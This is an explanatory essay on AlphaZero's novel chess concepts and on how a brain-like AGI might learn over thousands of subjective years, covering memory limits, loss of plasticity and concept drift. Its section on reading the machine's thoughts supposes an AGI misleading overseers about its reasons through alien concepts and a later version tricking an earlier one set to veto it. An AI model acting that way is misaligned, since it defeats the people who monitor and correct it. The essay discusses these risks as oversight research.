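Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that human players lacked. They started with positions where AlphaZero's search had clearly preferred one line of play to another. They then looked for a direction in the network's activity, v, that distinguished the two lines:

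v · (activity on the chosen line) > v · (activity on the rejected line)

This had to hold at each point along the lines, with the condition reversed for concepts to avoid, such as losing a piece. Many directions can satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one that used the least of the network's activity. Each direction was a candidate concept, and other positions that met the same conditions served as examples of it.

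Schut and colleagues filtered the candidate concepts with two tests. In the first, they checked whether another program without the concept played similar positions better after training on examples of it. In the second, they checked whether the concept was new by feeding positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games into the network. They kept a candidate only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from the human ones.

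In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would capture with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to the back row and regroups on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind it only roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, because a precise label would oversimplify it.

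They then tried to teach such concepts to four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The players first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the share of puzzles in which each player found AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
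|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but judging by the percentages, each test probably had only 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the fourth player solved one more puzzle after teaching than before. Together, the players would have solved 13 of 52 puzzles before teaching and 24 of 52 after. The improvement is probably more than luck, though the second set of puzzles may have been easier.

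The players might also have learned a simpler lesson, that AlphaZero's answer is often not the obvious move. A fair test would include a second group of grandmasters who studied surprising solutions based on unrelated concepts. If this group improved as much on the final puzzles, the gains would not have come from the concepts. The grandmasters' comments did suggest that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans, but Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and small-scale.

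The concepts may also be less alien than the novelty test suggests. Schut and colleagues found that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that break with traditional principles, though a new combination can be a new concept if it helps in positions that had seemed unrelated. Comparing the concepts with past games also cannot rule out that some player had already thought of them.

AlphaZero therefore seems to have found usable concepts beyond those in human play, and some of the world's best players could apparently learn a few of them from a small number of examples. Like Go professionals, chess experts had levelled off while there were still ideas they could learn. We do not know how late in AlphaZero's training these concepts appeared, so they may have required far less than the full 30,000 years.

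### Why chess suits this kind of learning

Board games are unusually well suited to very long practice. AlphaZero had the exact rules, so it could simulate any number of realistic games, and every game ended with a clear result. A hospital doctor who treats 200 patients a year would need 220,000 years to treat 44 million patients, and the feedback would be much less clear.

AlphaZero learns very differently from the brain. It makes tiny adjustments over millions of games and cannot read a chess book or ask a stronger player for an explanation. Its developers also decide when its learning slows and when it ends. A person who could practise for 30,000 years might level off much earlier or much later than AlphaZero did.

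Chess may understate what long practice can achieve, because AlphaZero could only combine ideas from within the game, whereas a scientist can borrow a method from another field or start working on a different question. A learner with a whole world to study would have far more ideas to combine, though it would often wait much longer to find out which ones worked.

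## Brain-like AGI that learns for thousands of subjective years

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do whatever people can do with their minds, such as running a company or founding a new science. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks researchers may build one by reverse-engineering or reinventing the learning algorithms of the human brain. He describes this scenario in a series of essays that he was still revising in March 2026. A brain-like AGI would learn much as people do, but it would have no fixed lifespan, so it could keep studying the world after eighty years.

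### One lifetime as one training run

Byrnes thinks more than 90 per cent of the human brain starts with no useful knowledge and learns everything within a lifetime. The main exceptions are the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which supply reflexes and drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. These two regions steer the rest of the brain by rewarding some thoughts and actions and punishing others. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the steering part, including the rewards, and the machine would learn the rest.

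Developers of today's language models usually train a network, freeze its weights (the strengths of its connections) and then release it. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to use continual learning, so one training run would correspond to one lifetime, with no set end. If such a system had learned that employers buy less labour when wages rise, and then read that many studies find no job losses from minimum wages, it would work out a more nuanced view and build on it later, whether it was still in the laboratory or already at work.

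The machine would also invent its own concepts, which people would have to interpret. Byrnes compares this to trying to judge how well Magnus Carlsen is playing chess from a list of all the connections in his brain during the game.

How long a thousand years of learning would take depends on the machine's speed:

calendar time = subjective time / speed relative to a human

| Speed | 30 subjective years take | 1,000 subjective years take | Subjective length of a one-day wait |
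|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 3 years | 100 years | 10 days |
| 100 times human | 110 days | 10 years | 100 days |
| 10,000 times human | 26 hours | 37 days | 27 years |

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to run at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a thousand subjective years would take between a decade and a century. He also thinks training a powerful AGI from scratch might take only weeks or months, which would give it a few years or decades of experience at these speeds. To gain a thousand years of experience, an AGI would therefore have to run for much longer than its initial training, or much faster than he expects.

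The last column of the table shows a disadvantage of speed. A medical trial that follows patients for five years would last 500 subjective years for a machine running at 100 times human speed. The machine would have to spend most of its life reading and thinking, with few new observations. It would not run out of things to read. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) uses a collection of text with 6.3 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Reading it all at 100,000 tokens a day would take about 170,000 years, though the reader would presumably find fewer and fewer new ideas.

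### Which human limits would carry over

The machine would not have to age as people do, because its owners could replace worn-out hardware. Whether it kept trying to improve would depend on its rewards. It might keep exploring if it were rewarded for satisfying curiosity, but if it were rewarded only for finishing routine work, it could settle for a few familiar methods, as many people do.

Missing feedback would still be a problem, though records could supply some of it. Sotala points out that chess players learn by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then looking it up. A machine could do the same with recorded conversations, videos and scientific papers. But records show only what happened, so a therapist's notes cannot show how a patient would have responded to a different remark. A machine that simulated the patient would rely on its own understanding of people,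 including any mistakes in that understanding.

Some events would remain hard to predict however long the machine studied. In many systems, such as the weather, a small error in the first measurement grows over time. If errors double every d days, then

forecast range = d × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

If errors double every two days, a forecaster who can tolerate an error 32 times the initial one can forecast ten days ahead. To forecast twenty days ahead, they need initial measurements 32 times as precise, and to forecast thirty days ahead, 1,024 times as precise as the original ones. Improvements in measurement that took centuries might add only a few weeks to such forecasts.

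Sotala accepts that such limits exist but doubts that people are close to them. In a forecasting tournament Philip Tetlock helped run, the best amateurs predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted them 100 days ahead. Better tools can also help, since weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. But geopolitical forecasts that are reasonably accurate for the coming year are close to chance at three to five years.

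A machine that had learned everything its teachers knew would have to find new ideas on its own, as scientists at the front of a field do. Its owners could give it colleagues by copying it, which no one can do for a human expert.

### Memory in a network of fixed size

Whether forgetting would hold the machine back depends on its capacity. The brain stores memories by changing synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each new memory can overwrite part of an old one. *Computational principles of biological memory* (Benna and Fusi, 2015) explains that synapses that change easily record new memories well but keep old ones poorly, while synapses that rarely change have the opposite problem.

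A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose a network has N synapses, each either strong or weak, and each new memory has a probability p of resetting any given synapse. All the other memories act as noise. After t later memories, the strength of the original memory relative to this noise is roughly

signal / noise = √N × p × e^(−pt)

and the memory is lost when the ratio falls below 1. With a million synapses and a p of 10 per cent, a memory starts out 100 times as strong as the noise but disappears after 46 more memories. With a p of 1 per cent, it starts out only ten times as strong but lasts for 230. The longest-lasting setting preserves about 370 memories, all of them faint from the start. Larger networks help surprisingly little. With 100 times as many synapses, the 46 rises only to 69, and the 370 to about 3,700.

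Benna and Fusi designed a more complex synapse that does much better. They compare it to a row of beakers joined by tubes, in which the level of liquid in the first beaker is the strength of the connection. Storing a memory adds liquid to this beaker or removes some. The change spreads into larger and larger beakers through narrower and narrower tubes, and the later beakers slowly influence the first one in return. The memory then fades in proportion to 1/√t instead of exponentially, so

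signal / noise ≈ √(N/t)

and the memory lasts until t is close to N. A network with 100 times as many synapses can hold nearly 100 times as many memories. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* notes that Benna and Fusi also proved an upper bound of this kind for any synapse whose strength can vary only within limits. Roxin and Fusi (2013), in *Efficient Partitioning of Memory Systems and Its Importance for Memory Consolidation*, reach a longer memory in another way, by passing memories from easily changed regions of a network to more stable ones. How long memories last then grows in proportion to the number of regions.

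A machine with a fixed network could therefore learn for a thousand years but would not remember all of them. A network with room for 80 years of such memories would need at least 12 times as many synapses to hold a thousand years' worth. A full network need not lose all its memories, however. *Stochastic consolidation of lifelong memory* reports that early models of memory lost everything once they had stored more than a critical number of items, but that letting synapses decay avoids this because old memories then make way for new ones.

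These calculations apply to random memories that have nothing in common. Concepts depend on what experiences share, so a doctor can forget nearly all her patients and still remember what they taught her about tuberculosis. As its network filled up, the machine would therefore run out of room for separate facts well before its concepts stopped improving.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

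A network can also become worse at learning anything new, whether or not it has forgotten what it knew, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, after training on 1,200 pictures. Early on, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they were little better than a simple linear model, and some were worse.

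In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to recognise 100 classes of object, adding five at a time. Its earlier training helped at first but began to hinder it after 40 classes. By the end, the network was 5 per cent less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100.

Loss of plasticity can happen even when the task stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on a floor with constant friction and improved for about 3 million time steps. Then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed at every attempt.

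Inside these networks, the weights kept growing, and many units (artificial neurons) became inactive or duplicated others. Dohare and colleagues found that penalising large weights often helped, but their own method, continual backpropagation, usually worked better. It regularly gives the least useful units new random connections, so the network always has some fresh units to learn with. In one network, it reset about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates. With this method, the picture networks showed no lasting decline over 5,000 tasks.

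Such resets might be risky in a very long life, because a unit that has hardly contributed for a century may hold the only record of something the machine will need again. Other remedies have drawbacks too. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reduced the problem by changing how units respond to their inputs, but the programs still could not make good use of what they had learned earlier. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) presents evidence that purely linear networks keep their plasticity, but these networks can learn only linear relationships, so the researchers look for ways to make more capable networks learn like linear ones.

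Language models lose plasticity as well, though larger ones do so later. Hernandez-Garcia and his co-authors trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they tested how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight. Practice with other languages first made learning Vietnamese easier for most models, then gradually made it harder. The smallest models declined from the first cycle onwards, while one with 83 million parameters (adjustable settings) declined only after the seventh. The decline began after roughly

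number of tasks = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × (number of parameters)^0.83

where one task is 5 billion tokens of one language. A model ten times as large can therefore learn for nearly seven times as long before its plasticity declines. The formula predicts that a model with a billion parameters would begin to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. At 100,000 tokens a day, that is almost 50,000 years of reading.

This forecast is rough, because the largest model in the study had only 314 million parameters and some of the others did not fit the formula well. But it agrees with a 2025 study that the paper describes, in which models with 1 billion parameters became harder to adapt after training on more than 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent decline by that point. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found the problem in three small models that learned all eight languages at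 once, though the effect was small enough for differences between languages to obscure it. They measured several internal changes, such as inactive units, but none fully explained the decline.

If plasticity declined at the same rate in a brain-like AGI, a thousand years of reading would not be a problem. But a brain-like system would presumably learn far more from each sentence than a language model does, so the number of tokens may be the wrong measure. The human brain is not a reliable guide either, because evolution didn't select for the ability to learn for a thousand years. A faithful copy of the brain's algorithms might fail in ways that don't appear within a human lifespan.

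### Minds that become set in their ways

The economist Robin Hanson expects long experience to make even a mind on perfect hardware inflexible. He has written mainly about ems, which are software emulations of particular human brains. He thinks their careers could last a subjective century or more, but that they would become less flexible with subjective age. Lemire (2015), in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, says Hanson similarly thinks ordinary software becomes harder to change the more engineers modify it, until they have to throw it away. Lemire disagrees, and thinks old software fails because people stop updating it while the systems around it change.

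If Hanson is right, the constant updating in a machine that learns continually should make it less flexible over time, whereas Lemire's view implies that the updating should keep it flexible. The experiments with neural networks give Hanson some support, since updating alone damaged the networks' ability to learn. Scientists' tendency to rely on older and older literature from their first papers onwards also gives him some support. But continual backpropagation repaired much of the damage in the networks, so engineers may be able to fix inflexibility in machines.

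Owners might not need to fix this inflexibility. In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, most ems are near their most productive age, which he puts at a subjective 50 or more. Most are also copies that exist only for a short task. A company that can copy its best worker at that age has little reason to keep running one that has become inflexible. Very old machine minds might therefore be rare even if they were possible.

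### Would its concepts stay human?

Sotala gives a reason to expect at least some of an AGI's concepts to be familiar to us. Human experts learn to notice the smallest set of cues they need for a correct decision, and a machine would gain nothing by using more information than necessary. An early draft made the broader claim that AI systems will form roughly human-like representations. The published version limits this claim to some of a system's models, and allows that others might use a machine's ability to process more data at once.

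The narrower claim is more convincing. The smallest useful set of cues depends on who is using them, and human memory is limited. Sotala cites an estimate by Gary Klein that people can mentally simulate only about three causes and six steps. In one of Klein's examples, a professor predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to market reforms by thinking about inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. A machine that could follow thousands of firms at once might not need such broad categories. Even for people, human experts' concepts may not be the best available, since Go professionals abandoned some of their old principles once they had better programs to learn from.

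Sotala thinks that even a machine with only human-like concepts could become far more capable than people, because it could combine many more concepts in each simulation. He sees no reason for the benefits of intelligence to stop at the human level, which depends partly on unrelated constraints such as the width of the birth canal and the brain's need for energy.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth goes further than Sotala with his natural abstraction hypothesis. He argues that the structure of the world leads very different learners to the same concepts. For example, a box of gas contains far too many molecules to track, and their collisions soon make the details of their movements useless for prediction. But a few overall properties, such as temperature and pressure, remain useful. Any learner, human or machine, that tries to predict how the gas will affect its surroundings should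 discover these properties. If "tree" and "person" are like "temperature" in this way, a machine should keep these concepts however long it learns.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises three objections. There may be many equally good ways to divide up the world, and people may have chosen theirs to suit human needs and brains. Other concepts may be more useful than ours for difficult problems. The true structure of the world may be very strange, in which case a machine's concepts would become stranger as they became more accurate.

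*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* applies these objections more to some kinds of concept than to others. People still recognise dogs by much the same features as the ancient Greeks did, and there may be no better way. Physics has changed beyond recognition since then, and a superhuman machine would probably change it again. Concepts such as the pawn in chess are useful only within an activity, so nobody would form them without it. A machine that invented new activities would need new concepts for them.

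This division seems more plausible than a single answer for all concepts. Old concepts can survive the discovery of deeper ones. Physicists now explain heat by the motion of molecules, but they still use temperature. They also calculate the path of a cannonball without quantum mechanics, because the simpler method takes much less work. A machine with limited computing power would have the same reason to keep simple concepts. AlphaZero's network contained both familiar concepts, such as king safety, and patterns that researchers could not explain.

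### Reading the machine's thoughts

Byrnes doubts that people could check a brain-like AGI's thoughts one by one. A mind working at human speed might have ten thoughts a second, so one running 100 times faster would have a thousand. He also expects there to be millions of such machines. He considers partly automating the checks, using trained predictors to score each thought on things people care about, such as honesty.

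If the machine's concepts stayed close to human ones, researchers could find its concepts of "person" and "lie" early on and keep using them to monitor it. But its concepts might stop changing only after they had developed far beyond ours. They would then be very hard to interpret, though a successful interpretation would remain valid. If the concepts never stopped changing, any interpretation would gradually go out of date.

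Researchers could notice many dangerous plans if they understood the machine's concepts of people and harm, even if they did not understand its physics. However, a plan based on unfamiliar physics could be dangerous without any step that looked harmful to them. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* also warns that unfamiliar concepts would make it easier for a machine to mislead people about its reasons. In a more extreme case, the machine might abandon a category its goals depend on. If its goal is to protect human beings and it stops thinking of "human being" as a real category, nobody can be sure what it will do.

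Speed would make monitoring harder. If researchers needed a week to interpret the machine's concepts, a machine running at 100 times human speed would learn for almost two subjective years in the meantime. Researchers could pause its learning during each inspection, but Byrnes thinks a mind that cannot learn continually is like a person with severe amnesia, so the machine would be much less useful until they finished. He also discusses letting a saved earlier version veto some of the later version's decisions. But the later version might trick the earlier one, or it might have changed for the better and be held back.

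### Many copies instead of one long life

Raising a human expert takes decades, and the result is one person. Byrnes points out that after training one brain-like AGI, its owners could copy it a thousand times and give each copy a different job. The total experience would be

subjective years = copies × speed × calendar years

so a thousand copies at 100 times human speed would gain 100,000 subjective years of experience in one calendar year. Each copy would be only a hundred years older.

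How much this differs from one very long life depends on how well the copies share what they learn. AlphaZero is the extreme case, since thousands of chips played games that all trained the same network. Sotala imagines something similar for general intelligence, with many streams of attention that can immediately use each other's discoveries. But brain-like copies that learned separately might store the same concept in different connections, which would make their knowledge hard to merge. They might have to talk and write to each other as people do, though even that helps. In Tetlock's tournament, teams beat individuals with similar training by 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year, on an error scale where random guessing scores 0.5, although each member had to read much of the same material.

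More copies cannot always replace more time. Someone has to develop calculus before anyone can use it to describe how fluids move. If a discovery requires twenty concepts in sequence and each takes a subjective year to develop, no number of copies can make the discovery in less than twenty subjective years. Copies would help most where there are many independent ideas to try, but even there the gains could be small. If improvements come from purely random attempts, a thousand times as many attempts would be expected to produce only about seven more improvements.

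Owners could make two other changes that are impossible for a person. They could enlarge the network when its memory filled up, although this would give researchers more to interpret. They could also start new copies from a version saved before it became committed to its early ideas. These copies could bring fresh ideas, as young scientists do in their fields.

A community of such machines might be more like a civilisation than one very old person. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a hypothetical modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a bag of electronics and struggles to explain how they work. But a child born in 500 could probably have learned modern physics in about twenty years with modern teachers. People might be able to learn many of a machine's concepts the same way. They would need the machine to teach them honestly, and they could not learn any concept too complicated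 for a human mind to hold.
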